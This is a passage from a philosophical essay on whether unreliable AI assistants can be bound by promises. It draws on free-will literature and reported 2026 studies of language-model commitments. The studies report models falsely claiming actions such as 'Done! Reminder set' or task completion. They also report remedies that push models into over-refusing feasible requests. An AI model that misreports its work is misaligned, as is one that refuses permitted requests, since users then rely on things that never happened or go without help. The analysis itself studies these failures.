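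Many philosophers reject the third step, that an act with a definite probability cannot be free. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo reports that Laura Ekstrom accuses van Inwagen of confusing two meanings of "chance". An act whose probability was less than 1 is a matter of chance in one sense, but the agent may still have planned it and had reasons for it. Shabo defends van Inwagen. He imagines a device that lights up red or white at random when Clara turns a key. She decides whether to turn the key, but it isn't up to her which light comes on. He then imagines that scientists have hidden a smaller device in her head, which scrambles her brain signals as she deliberates and makes each of her possible choices equally likely. Shabo challenges libertarians to explain how an ordinary undetermined choice differs from one randomised by such a device.

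Libertarians can answer that human choices, unlike the lights, do not come from a known randomising mechanism. A model's outputs do, which seems to make the assistant's position worse than Clara's normal one. But the sampler is not much like the device in her head, which replaces her deliberation with even odds. At an ordinary temperature, the sampler adds some noise to the result of the model's processing. In the earlier example with a score gap of 4 points, the assistant withholds the file about 98% of the time at temperature 1, and it does so because of the scores that its own processing produced. Raising the temperature far enough turns the sampler into something like Shabo's device. With the same scores, the assistant withholds the file 73% of the time at a temperature of 4 and only 52% of the time at 40, where the sampler almost ignores the scores.

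### Ninety-eight per cent

Mele considers an agent who can do something with 98% reliability in normal circumstances. According to Kittle, Mele suggests that even this agent may not be in a position to promise to do it, especially if the 2% of failures come from inside the agent, such as from tiny muscle spasms or stray neuron firings that make him lose control.

One explanation for why the source of a failure matters is that promises have tacit exceptions. If I promise to meet you at six and a fallen tree blocks the railway line, you will probably accept that my promise wasn't meant to cover fallen trees. But it can hardly have a tacit exception for my own lapses, because they are part of what you wanted protection from. The assistant's failures under random sampling are like my lapses if the sampler is part of the assistant. If the sampler is separate equipment that the firm has attached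 to the model, they look more like the fallen tree.

How good 98% is also depends on how many occasions the promise covers. For a single request, it is a respectable figure. But the assistant promised *never* to share the contract. If requests are independent and it declines each with probability 0.98, then the probability of no leak in n requests is 0.98^n. For fifty requests, this is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.364

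or about 36%. (The figure of 40% for the earlier example was a little higher because the keep rate there was 98.2%.) On average, there will be one leak in every fifty requests, and by the thirty-fifth request it is more likely than not that the file has gone out.

| Number of requests | No leak, if kept 98% of the time | No leak, if kept 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
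| 35 | 49% | 97% |
| 50 | 36% | 95% |
| 200 | 2% | 82% |

These figures assume that the assistant's responses are independent. Suppose instead that a single hidden factor, such as how the firm has configured the assistant that month, determines all fifty responses, with a 98% chance that the assistant declines every request and a 2% chance that it grants every one. It still declines 98% of requests on average, but the chance of getting through all fifty without a leak is 98% instead of 36%. Before relying on such a promise, one needs to know how the failures are distributed as well as how common they are.

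An agent that keeps its word on 98% of occasions may therefore be in a good position to promise something once, but not to promise it forever. It may still be obligated on each occasion. An assistant that has promised to decline certain requests is as able to decline the fiftieth as it was to decline the first.

### Promising, being obliged and being responsible

Kittle uses an extreme case to distinguish the ability one needs to promise an action from the ability one needs to be responsible for it. Ron is in hospital, partly paralysed after an attack by his archenemy. When he tries to move his right arm, he succeeds about 10% of the time, and nothing determines in advance whether he will. He can't promise to move it, although he can promise to try. When his enemy leans over the bed to taunt him, Ron tries to strike him and lands a blow that kills him. Kittle puts the chance of this at about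 4% but holds that Ron is responsible for the killing.

This seems right, and it shows that people can be responsible for doing things they could not have promised to do. But a weak ability is not always enough for responsibility. Ron had only a 4% chance of killing his enemy if he tried, but he could very reliably refrain from striking. Kittle argues that this reliable ability to refrain is essential to Ron's responsibility, because people are to blame for what they do only if they could have done something that would have kept them free of blame. Mele had conjectured that the ability to act otherwise need never be more reliable than the ability to do the thing itself, and Kittle offers Ron as a counterexample.

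Applied to the contract, Kittle's view means that the assistant can be responsible for sending the file, even though it does so in only 2% of runs, provided that it could withhold the file very reliably. Whether 98% is reliable enough is a serious question. If the assistant managed to withhold the file only 10% of the time, however hard it tried, it would be more like Ron when he fails to wave to a nurse, which nobody would blame him for, than like Ron when he strikes his enemy.

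An agent can have an obligation without the kind of ability that would make his promise to meet it dependable. Suppose a man loses his temper and hits his son about one evening in fifty. His keep rate would be 98%, and his own temper causes the failures. His wife would be unwise to rely on a promise that he will never do it again. But he ought not to hit the boy on any evening, including those when he does, and it would be outrageous for him to claim that his temper had cancelled the duty.

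A supporter of premise (2) could answer that this duty does not come from a promise, and that promissory obligations require more. But suppose that the man promises his wife never to hit the boy again and then does. It is natural to say that he has also broken his word to her. If he doubted that he could keep the promise when he made it, van Inwagen would call the promise defective, but a defective promise can still bind. A promise made with no intention of keeping it is defective too, and we still hold the liar to it. To conclude that the assistant has no obligation because its promise was defective, one would need to show that this particular defect makes a promise void.

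An ability probably has to reach some level of reliability before a promise to use it can be binding. If Ron promised the nurse that he would press a button with his right hand at midnight, tried his best and failed, it would be odd to say that he had an obligation to press it. If he did wrong, it was in telling her that he would. These cases suggest that the level lies between Ron's 10% and the violent father's 98%, and they give no reason to think that it is the same for every promise.

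### Fixing the sampler

One can test whether randomness itself makes a difference by removing it. Suppose the engineers have the sampling program calculate its seed from the text in the context, so that the same context always produces the same output but a different context leads to a different draw. (Lowering the temperature to zero would also remove the randomness, but it would make the assistant choose the higher-scoring option every time.) In the saved conversation, the assistant now does the same thing in all hundred runs, and there is a 98% chance that it withholds the file. Even if it does, it may send the file in other conversations. Imagine a hundred differently worded emails that ask for the contract. The original assistant declines each of them with a probability of 98%. The fixed-seed assistant always gives the same answer to the same email, and on average it sends the file in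 reply to two of the hundred. Suppose it is exactly two. If a stranger is equally likely to send any of the hundred emails, the employee faces the same 2% risk with either assistant.

If we judge ability separately for each email, the fixed assistant can decline ninety-eight and cannot decline the other two. By "ought implies can", it would then be obliged to decline exactly the emails it was going to decline anyway, so it could never violate an obligation. The same would be true of every agent whose behaviour is fully determined, possibly including human beings. Some philosophers who think that determinism rules out free will may accept this result, but it is a general claim about determinism, not about unreliable promisors.

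On Jaster's approach, we look at a range of relevant situations instead of one. If all hundred emails are relevant, and the assistant intends to decline each of them, the fixed assistant has the same success rate as the original. Fixing the sampler changes which requests lead to a leak but not how often leaks occur, so there is no reason to think that only one of the assistants has an obligation. It would also be odd if the firm could give its assistant an obligation by fixing the seed and remove it by letting the seed vary.

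The setting does change how the promise fails in practice. If fifty strangers send the same email and it is one of the ninety-eight, the fixed assistant will decline every time, while the original assistant has a 36% chance of declining all fifty times. If the email is one of the other two, the fixed assistant will send the file every time. A stranger who discovers that email can keep using it, and an engineer who discovers it can reproduce the failure and try to repair it.

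## How often do language models do what they said they would do?

In 2026, several research teams tested parts of premise (3), the claim that a model does not reliably do what it promised. In one set of experiments, models departed from an announced plan more than half the time. In another, they said they would follow a policy and then did so in about 95% of runs. The results differ this much partly because models fail in different ways. An assistant may promise something that none of its tools can do, miss the moment to act, do something else because it brings a larger reward, or get a different result from one run to the next for no visible reason. These failures have different implications for whether it *can* keep its word.

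### Promises that nothing could carry out

Tang and colleagues detect empty commitments, such as a reminder promised by a chatbot with no scheduler, from a single reply, without waiting to see what happens the next day. Their test has three steps:

1. A language model reads the reply and lists every promise about what will happen after the assistant has handed control back to the user. It notes who is to act, what will trigger the action and what the action requires. It does not know which tools the assistant had, so the tools cannot influence what it counts as a promise.
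2. Fixed rules compare these requirements with the assistant's tools. The promise is feasible if some sequence of steps open to the assistant would carry it out in time. A few unusual promises go back to the model, this time with a list of the tools.
3. If the promise is feasible but depends on a tool, a program checks whether the assistant called that tool before handing back control.

An assistant may be unable to keep a promise because it lacks the necessary tool, as when an assistant without email access offers to email a summary. It may also not be running when it needs to act. Or the promise may require someone else to act, as in "A colleague will call you back", and the assistant may have no way to ask them.

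The researchers tested four small, openly available models on 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", in five tool set-ups. The table gives the share of replies that failed when the instructions did not mention what the assistant could do between messages. A reply fails if it makes an infeasible promise, reports an action that never happened ("Done! Reminder set"), or makes a feasible promise without the tool call it needs.

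| Tools | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools (clock, calculator, document search) | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and tickets for human staff | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty promise and 8.7% reported an action that never happened. The best of the four models failed in 35.5% of its replies and the worst in 59.7%. Replies failed most often when the user asked the model to remember something for next time. When the researchers pooled these results with those for a customer-support version of the assistant, 82% of replies to such requests failed, compared with 19% of replies to requests to watch for an event.

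A much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of its replies without tools. In 81.6% of them, it openly declined or explained how the user could arrange the matter. But GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own.

The figure of 45.9% is probably too high. Two people labelled 300 of the small models' replies and judged that some of those the checker had flagged were honest refusals or requests for more information. If we drop every disputed flag and don't add the failures the checker missed, the figure falls to 31.5%. The figure also depends on the choice of requests. The researchers wrote just over half of them by filling in templates, including almost all the memory requests. Replies to the template requests failed about 52% of the time, compared with 26% for commands that people had given to voice assistants.

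The figure also doesn't describe ordinary conversation, in which people seldom ask a chatbot to do something later. In logs of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the checker flagged about 2.7 empty promises per thousand replies. People reviewed 49 of these and confirmed only 7. Many of the others were promises inside a story or an email that the user had asked the chatbot to write.

If the conversation were rerun with new random sampling, the chatbot might not make an empty promise, but it could not keep such a promise in any run.

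### Reminders that the assistant never set

A scheduler makes a promised reminder possible, but the assistant still has to use it. When the small models had a scheduler, they failed to make the necessary tool call for 7.6% of the feasible promises that required one, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail, such as the time. The rate was 8.6% for promises that depended on the memory tool and 2.3% for those that depended on tickets. For GPT-6.1 Sol with a scheduler, it was 1.2%. The share of promises that would have gone unfulfilled may be higher, because the program checks only that the assistant called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

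An assistant that says "I'll remind you at nine" and ends its turn without calling the scheduler resembles Adams, who stayed at home until he could no longer get to lunch on time. The assistant could have scheduled the reminder at any point before its turn ended, but not afterwards. The only reason it can't send the reminder at nine the next morning is that it didn't schedule it the day before.

The models that were most careful about promising were not the best at using their tools. Llama 3.1 8B failed in half of its replies without tools, but with a scheduler it backed 77% of its replies with a call, far more than any other model. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B declined more often without tools, but with a scheduler they still declined 9% and 15% of the requests they could have carried out.

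Tang and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the failures. The first added a few facts to the instructions, for example that the assistant runs only when the user sends a message. The second added orders to call the right tool immediately or else say plainly that the assistant could not help. The third ran the checker on every finished reply and had the model rewrite those that failed. The table shows the changes in percentage points. An over-refusal is a reply that declines something the assistant could have done.

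| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give orders | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Telling the assistant what it cannot do takes almost no effort, and it nearly halved the failures where the assistant had no tools, but a quarter of the replies still failed. Before the change, one could defend the assistant on the grounds that nobody had told it about its limits. That defence no longer works when it has been told that it cannot act between messages and promises to do so anyway. It is also hard to argue that such a promise meets Searle's requirement that a sincere speaker believe he can do what he promises.

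Giving orders prevented more failures, but it made the models turn down reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting replies gave the best results, but it requires a check on every reply and, in this experiment, a second draft of about 29% of them. It also increased over-refusals by 5 points in the set-up with a memory tool. Rewriting removes the promise but leaves the assistant's tool calls unchanged, so the user still gets no reminder, but at least knows to set an alarm.

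### Missing the right moment

Even an assistant that keeps running has to remember to act at the right time. Psychologists call this prospective memory, and they test it with a board game called Virtual Week, in which players have to remember errands while going through an ordinary week. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) turns the game into a text-based test for language models. Its simulated week has 80 steps. At each one, the model reads a short scene, chooses one of three everyday activities and decides whether any of its pending tasks is due. Some tasks depend on the time, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00, and others on an event, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens. The model sometimes has to check a clock, an inbox or another source to find out whether a task is due. Some tasks carry over from one day to another, and later messages cancel or change others.

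The score has to penalise a model for acting too often as well as for missing things, since a model that did everything at every step would never miss a task. Liu and Gabriel use a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due tasks the model did, FP the number of actions it took that were not due, and FN the number of due tasks it missed. A model that did 50 of 81 due tasks and took 20 actions that were not due would score 100/(100 + 20 + 31), or about 66%.

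Eight models went through the week in eight different set-ups. The average score was 60.0% without any help and 65.1% in the best set-up, where the model could turn on a regular prompt to consider checking its sources. The abstract attributes the 65.1% to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the results show that it is the average for all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%, the highest in the study.

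F1 penalizes unnecessary actions, so it is not the same as a keep rate. But the published totals allow an estimate of the share of due tasks that the models did. If each of the 81 scored tasks came due once, the models did about 61% of them in the best set-up and 55% without help. In another set-up, the models kept a running to-do list. They still did about 55% of the tasks by the same calculation, but their F1 score rose to 62.8% because they took fewer unnecessary actions.

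The models did badly when they had to look for the cue themselves. In the best set-up, they did 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock but only 10.0% of those that required checking another source. Prompting them automatically every thirty minutes raised the second figure to 15.8%, but it also increased unnecessary actions from 178 to 489 across the eight models. Checking more often was not enough. When a coordinating model directed three others, the models checked their sources 1,661 times, compared with 130 times in the best set-up, and their average score was 45.2%. In every set-up, the models did no more than half of the tasks that carried over from an earlier day and no more than half of those that changed along the way.

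Not all of these failures are forgetting. A man may remember that he has to take his tablets at nine and still miss the time because he never looks at the clock. Liu and Gabriel similarly think the main difficulty is judging when to act. The 10.0% figure happens to match the success rate of Ron, the partly paralysed man who could move his arm one time in ten. But Ron fails while trying as hard as he can, whereas nothing prevents a model from checking the inbox, where it would often have found the cue.

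The study has some limits as evidence about promises. All the models went through the same simulated week, only once per set-up, so the results do not show how much a second attempt would have differed. The tasks also came from the scenario, and the models never told anybody that they would take the medication or book the appointment. Saying so might have changed the results.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

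In the games run by Shi and colleagues, models deviated from their announced actions 56.6% of the time, even though they knew exactly when to act and could easily have done what they announced. The figure is striking, but readers need to know how the games worked to interpret it.

In one of the six games, each player has five tokens and may put any number into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. With three players, each token a player contributes returns him only half a token, so he does best by keeping all five, but the group does best if everyone contributes everything. The model read the rules, a line stating what it had publicly announced and a summary of what the other players had announced, then made its actual choice.

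The researchers assigned these announcements to the models instead of letting them make their own. They used every possible combination so that all nine models would face the same opportunities to deviate. They also expected that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own. They may be right, but they did not test this, and the opposite could easily be true. A model that was going to keep its tokens could have announced that it would contribute none, and then done what it said.

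The models were also told to maximise their own payout. Their instructions did not describe the announcements as promises, and the games had no penalty for departing from them. We don't conclude that a card player who bluffs when told to win also breaks his word outside the game. The other players existed only as a line of text, so nobody relied on what the model had supposedly announced.

Some of the results look as if the announcements had no effect on what the models did. In the three-player token game, GPT-5 deviated from its announcement in 83% of cases. A player who always keeps every token would deviate just as often if the six possible announcements, from zero to five tokens, came up equally often, because only one in six would match. In another game, diners split the bill equally and each does best by ordering the expensive dish. GPT-5 deviated in 50% of cases there, as would a player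 who always orders the expensive dish and is assigned the announcement "cheap" half the time. The deviation rate therefore depends partly on which announcements the researchers assigned.

The appendix also shows who gained and who lost. Averaged over models, games and group sizes, the model benefited without making the group worse off in about 29% of all cases, or half of the deviations. In one game, for example, somebody has to volunteer to prevent a large loss for everyone. If two players say they will volunteer and one doesn't, that player gains a dollar and the loss is still averted, so the others would have little reason to complain. In about 16% of cases the model benefited at the group's expense, which is much closer to the kind of broken promise people worry about. In the remaining deviations, about 12% of cases, the model didn't benefit.

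The researchers put each case to each model five times at a temperature of 1 and scored only the most common answer. The 56.6% is therefore not the share of individual answers that departed from the announcement. A model that kept to it in three out of five samples in every case would have scored a perfect 0%, although it would have deviated 40% of the time. The appendix shows how often all five samples agreed:

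| Model | Cases in which it deviated | Cases in which all five samples agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 22.2% |

A model's answers to the same case can differ even when all of them deviate from what it announced. If it announced that it would contribute five tokens, for example, contributing two and contributing three are both deviations. Even so, the table shows that a model can deviate often without being unpredictable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deviated in more than half of the cases but nearly always gave the same answer to the same case, so random sampling explains very little of its behaviour. Qwen3-30B kept to its announcements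 far more often than any other model, although its answers varied the most.

Shi and colleagues also had another model read the explanations given for 20,428 deviations. Most explanations showed little or no sign that the model recognised it was departing from an announcement, and the researchers conclude that the models were mostly pursuing the payoff without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. This may be right, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so the explanations may have left things out, as people's brief explanations do.

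### Firm commitments under pressure

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first asked each model to say how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a workplace scenario with several options, only some of which complied with the rules, and finally challenged the option it picked. Most scenarios also included some pressure from the start, such as an urgent deadline or a manager who wanted the model to bend the rules. They tested three openly available models on 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields, with five runs of each scenario.

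Another model rated the opening statements on a scale from 1 (no commitment to compliance) to 5 (absolute commitment). Every statement scored at least 4. After the challenge, Gemma 4 31B ended up with an option that broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 6.2%. Someone who had only asked the models about their commitment would have found them equally trustworthy and could not have told which runs would fail.

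These keep rates, between 93.8% and 97.1%, are close to the 98% of the law firm's assistant, and the statements were at least about the model's own future conduct. But the models gave them as general answers to a question, not to a particular person who might rely on them. Some failures may also have been honest mistakes, since a model that chose the wrong option may have misread the policy. A multiple-choice test cannot distinguish this from giving in.

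The experiment mainly tested what happens when a company replaces the model behind an assistant. The researchers gave all three models the same description of a compliance-minded assistant and the same invented memories of resisting pressure. This text raised Gemma's compliance from 91.2% to 97.1% but made no measurable difference for the other two. With the text in place, replacing Gemma with either of the other models lowered compliance by about three percentage points, while switching between the other two changed it by less than one. An upgrade could therefore make the law firm's assistant worse at keeping its promise, even if its instructions and its record of the promise stay the same.

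### The same task, several times

In most of these experiments, each model had one attempt at each request, or the researchers pooled its attempts. Measuring how much a model's performance varies when nothing changes requires repeating the same task and looking at each result separately.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt. Researchers use two measures for k attempts, whose names are confusingly similar:

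pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If p is 0.8, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is only 33%. Pass@k is useful when someone can check the results and keep the best one, as a programmer can with several versions of the same code. Pass^k is useful when every attempt has to succeed. The assistant's chance of getting through fifty requests without leaking the contract, calculated earlier, is pass^k with k = 50.

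For a set of tasks, pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks, so it depends on how the successes are distributed. Suppose one agent always completes the same half of its tasks and never completes the rest, while another has a 50% chance at every task. Both succeed half the time on average, but pass^5 is 50% for the first agent and about 3% for the second. If you knew which tasks the first agent could do, you could rely on it completely for those, whereas the second could not responsibly promise to complete any task.

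Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of difference in 15 models, the newest of which date from 2026. They ran each model five times on 165 research tasks for a general assistant and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first imaginary agent would score 1 and the second close to 0, if one could run each of them often enough. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score too, so consistency has to be read alongside success.

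Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Accuracy improved considerably over the two years in which the models were released, but overall reliability, which also covers things like coping with reworded instructions, improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

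This happened although the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which in theory should make a model produce the same text every time. Some of the models did not allow a change of temperature, so part of the variation may be ordinary sampling. But output can vary even at temperature zero, because a computer rounds numbers as it adds them up, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with how many other requests the server is handling. If two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it. The law firm's engineers might therefore fix their assistant's seed and still find that it declines a request when the server is quiet and grants the same request when the server is busy.

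Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, found similar variation on 108 long professional tasks. They ran five agents five times on each task, left out runs that failed for outside reasons such as a server breakdown, and sorted the results into passes, partial successes and failures. Depending on the agent, the result changed category between runs on 18% to 46% of the tasks. The researchers regard a single pass in five attempts as luck that the benchmark has recorded as competence. This seems too harsh. Like the amateur basketball player at the free-throw line, an agent that completes a task once in five attempts has shown some ability to do it, though not enough to promise that it will.

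They also found that every agent sometimes claimed in its final message to have completed a task it had failed. For a promisee, the false claim may be worse than the failure itself. A client who wrongly believes a report is finished won't ask somebody else to finish it, and will only find out when he needs it.

### Inability, unreliability and choice

One can often tell whether a model was unable or merely unreliable by asking what would have to change for it to do what it said. The chatbot that promises a reminder without a scheduler is unable to keep its promise until it has that tool. An agent that completes a task in three out of five identical runs needs only another attempt, so it is unreliable. Most of the reminders that small models promised and did not set were also failures of reliability, since the same models usually called the scheduler when a promise depended on it. So were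 most of the tasks that models missed in the simulated week, though some of the smaller models did so badly with hidden cues that they may have lacked the ability.

The models in Shi and colleagues' games could have kept their announcements without effort, but they would have needed a different reason for acting. If a model can choose anything, these deviations are the best candidates for choices. The models also responded to what was at stake, which supports this reading. They deviated 73% of the time when they could benefit without harming the group, but only 38% of the time when they could benefit at the group's expense. This comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games. A better test would be to repeat the games with instructions to keep every announcement. If the deviations disappeared, that would show that the models had been able to keep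 their announcements in the original games.

The runs in which models declared a firm commitment and then broke the rules are harder to classify. Kang and colleagues ran each scenario five times but report only the totals, so we can't tell whether the model failed a few scenarios every time or many scenarios now and then. The first pattern would suggest that certain arguments persuade the model, and the second that it occasionally slips.

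The argument from unreliability depends on lapses by models that have the means to keep their promises and usually do. Empty promises fall under "ought implies can" even without premise (2). Deviations by choice count towards premise (3), because the model did not do what it announced, but they don't show that it was unable to. The lapses that do matter to the argument vary widely in frequency. With a scheduler, GPT-6.1 Sol failed to make the necessary tool call for about one promise in a hundred, while the models in the simulated week missed around four due tasks in ten. Premise (3) may well be true of a model's promise to watch an inbox until Thursday and false of the same model's promise to set a reminder now.

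## Are people any more consistent in keeping their word?

People forget errands, miss appointments and repeat things they promised to keep secret, and nobody concludes that they were free to do so. This is the basis for what we can call the parity argument. Its premises are that whether people keep their promises also varies with trivial features of their situation, and that their promises bind them anyway. If both are true, such variation alone cannot free a language model from its promises.

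The parity argument is a counterexample to premise (2), that an agent can do only what it would do reliably, because that premise would also free people from promises they keep unreliably. The argument does not show that a model's promises bind it, since a model might be unable to promise for some other reason, such as not meaning what it says. It also applies to a model only if people vary in keeping their promises in a similar way and to a similar degree.

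### Honesty, hurry and a coin in a phone box

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child who copied answers in class might be honest with money, and the average correlation between two tests of honesty was only about 0.23. A child's result on one test therefore accounted for about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in results on another.

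Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent forty theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who had been told they were late. These percentages are rough because the groups were small. Half of the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, which made no significant difference to whether they helped. This is an odd experiment to cite as evidence that people don't keep their word, because, as Darley and Batson pointed out, somebody was waiting for the students who hurried past, so they were keeping an appointment.

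The most striking result of this kind did not replicate in two later attempts in the 1970s. Isen and Levin (1972) had reported that 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a public telephone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing.

Philosophers known as situationists use these experiments to question whether people have characters in the ordinary sense. Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argues that few people have broad traits, such as honesty across many kinds of situation, though they may have narrow ones, such as honesty in exams. On this view, a man might keep his promises to his children but not to his colleagues, and it would be a mistake to call him either reliable or unreliable in general. Harman, in "Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology" (1999), goes further and suggests that ordinary character traits may not exist.

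The usual reply is that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as a single exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows. If each pair of tests correlates at r, then the total score on k tests and the total score on another k tests correlate at

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23, nine tests give a correlation of about 0.73. Fleeson (2001) found the same pattern in adults who recorded their own behaviour several times a day for two weeks or more. Each person's behaviour varied a great deal from hour to hour, but the averages for the two halves of their records correlated at around 0.9. Because people were describing themselves, the records may make them look more consistent than they are.

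This reply is more useful to some promisees than to others. An employer who assigns someone five hundred small tasks can rely on the average, but a traveller who needs one lift to the airport can't. The reply also doesn't weaken the parity argument. Fleeson thinks of a trait as a distribution of behaviour with a stable average and a wide spread, and a language model with a fixed temperature has something similar. If a stable average is enough for people to have a character despite their lapses, a model's lapses don't show that it lacks one.

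### What people do after promising

Helping a stranger and resisting the temptation to cheat are different from keeping a promise, so experiments on promises are better evidence for the first premise. In *Promises & Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), Californian students played a game in pairs. Player A could walk away, which gave both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it landed on a one. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had been selfish or the roll had been unlucky. In some sessions, B could first send A a note.

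Of the players who promised in the note to roll, 79% did so (38 of 48), compared with 33% of those who could have sent a promise but did not (14 of 43). Some of this gap may arise because people who already planned to roll were more willing to promise. But allowing notes raised the share of all B players who rolled from 44% to 67%. In another version, where both players received $7 if A walked away, allowing notes raised that share from 25% to 49%.

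Comparing the two versions suggests that a promise can make people's behavior depend less on their situation. The payment for walking away doesn't affect what B can earn once A has trusted him. Yet among players who could send notes but promised nothing, 56% rolled in the $5 version and only 16% in the $7 version. Among those who promised, 75% rolled in the $5 version and 83% in the $7 version. Each group had only 18 to 25 members, so this needs a larger test.

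Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises mainly because they would feel guilty about disappointing somebody who expects them to. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this against the simpler explanation that people want to keep their word. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs before a computer chose which of them would decide whether to roll. He then gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders were told about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the new partner was not told. When promisors kept their original partner, 73% rolled. When their new partner had received a promise from another student, 54% did, although they thought both kinds of partner expected about the same from them.

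Vanberg's result depends on the set-up. In a game where players sent a single one-way note instead of chatting, promisors rolled about as often for someone else's promisee (70%) as for their own (74%). Another experimental paper, *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, found evidence for both motives and for a third effect, that people are especially reluctant to disappoint an expectation created by a promise.

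Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, removed the strategic part of the game. They offered American online workers either 5 cents unconditionally or 15 cents in return for a promise to pay back 5 cents at the end of the survey. Workers who broke the promise faced no penalty. Of those who typed "I promise", 95% repaid, as did 94% of those who only clicked a button. When the instructions asked for the money back without using the word "promise", 74% repaid, and when repayment was simply an option, 33% did.

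People who prefer not to make promises might have turned down the larger sum, which would make those who promised look better than average. Counting everyone who received the offer allows for this. About 4% of those asked to type a promise took the larger sum and failed to repay, compared with about 24% of those who saw no mention of a promise. Since the versions were randomly assigned, the wording changed what roughly one person in five did.

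Repayment also depended on the amount and perhaps on being reminded. In a second study, 98% of promisors who had understood the task repaid 10 cents, and 89% repaid a dollar. Both studies reminded people of their promise just before they decided. A third study left out the reminder, among other changes, and 73% repaid. A guessing game excused about one in twenty of them from repaying, so the true rate of promise-keeping is slightly higher. A worker who has clicked through a long survey since promising is in a similar but milder position to a model whose promise has dropped out of its context.

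*Promises on the go* (2023) used the same design in a university cafeteria in Berlin. Students who accepted €4 promised to leave €2 in an envelope at the exit, where nobody could tell who had paid, and 63% did. In a control group free to choose how much to return, 22% returned at least €2. In a second experiment, students promised to post a stamped card within a week, and 54% of the cards arrived on time. Leaving out the word "promise" made no difference here (52%), perhaps because students in that group still ticked a box stating that they would post the card.

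| Experiment | Kept their promise | Did the same without promising |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game (Charness and Dufwenberg) | 79% | 33% |
| Own chat partner (Vanberg) | 73% | 52% |
| Online, 5 cents, typed promise (Woike and Kanngiesser) | 95% | 33% |
| Online, one dollar | 89% | 11% |
| Online, 10 cents, no reminder | 73% | 34% |
| Cafeteria, €2 (*Promises on the go*) | 63% | 22% |
| Cafeteria, postcard | 54% | not tested |

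Promising made a clear difference in every experiment that measured it, and the share of people who kept their word ranged from about half to nearly all. But these experiments offer limited support for the word "trivial" in the first premise, because posting a card takes effort, a dollar is worth more than ten cents, and forgetting is an ordinary human failing. When researchers varied something that really was trivial, the effect was often small. Typing a promise worked no better than clicking on one. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the handwritten notes with a printed slip reading "I promise to choose Roll", and 61% of promisors kept their word instead of 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The slips had a much larger effect on trust, as 56% of the players who received one trusted their partner, compared with 92% of those who received a handwritten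 promise. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig analysed 565 experiments on honesty in *The Truth About Lies* because earlier findings about when people are dishonest were partly contradictory.

The parity argument needs only a weaker first premise, that people's promise-keeping varies with things that don't affect what they owe. For example, a worker who promised to repay a dollar owes it whether or not the survey includes a reminder. The evidence supports this weaker premise well.

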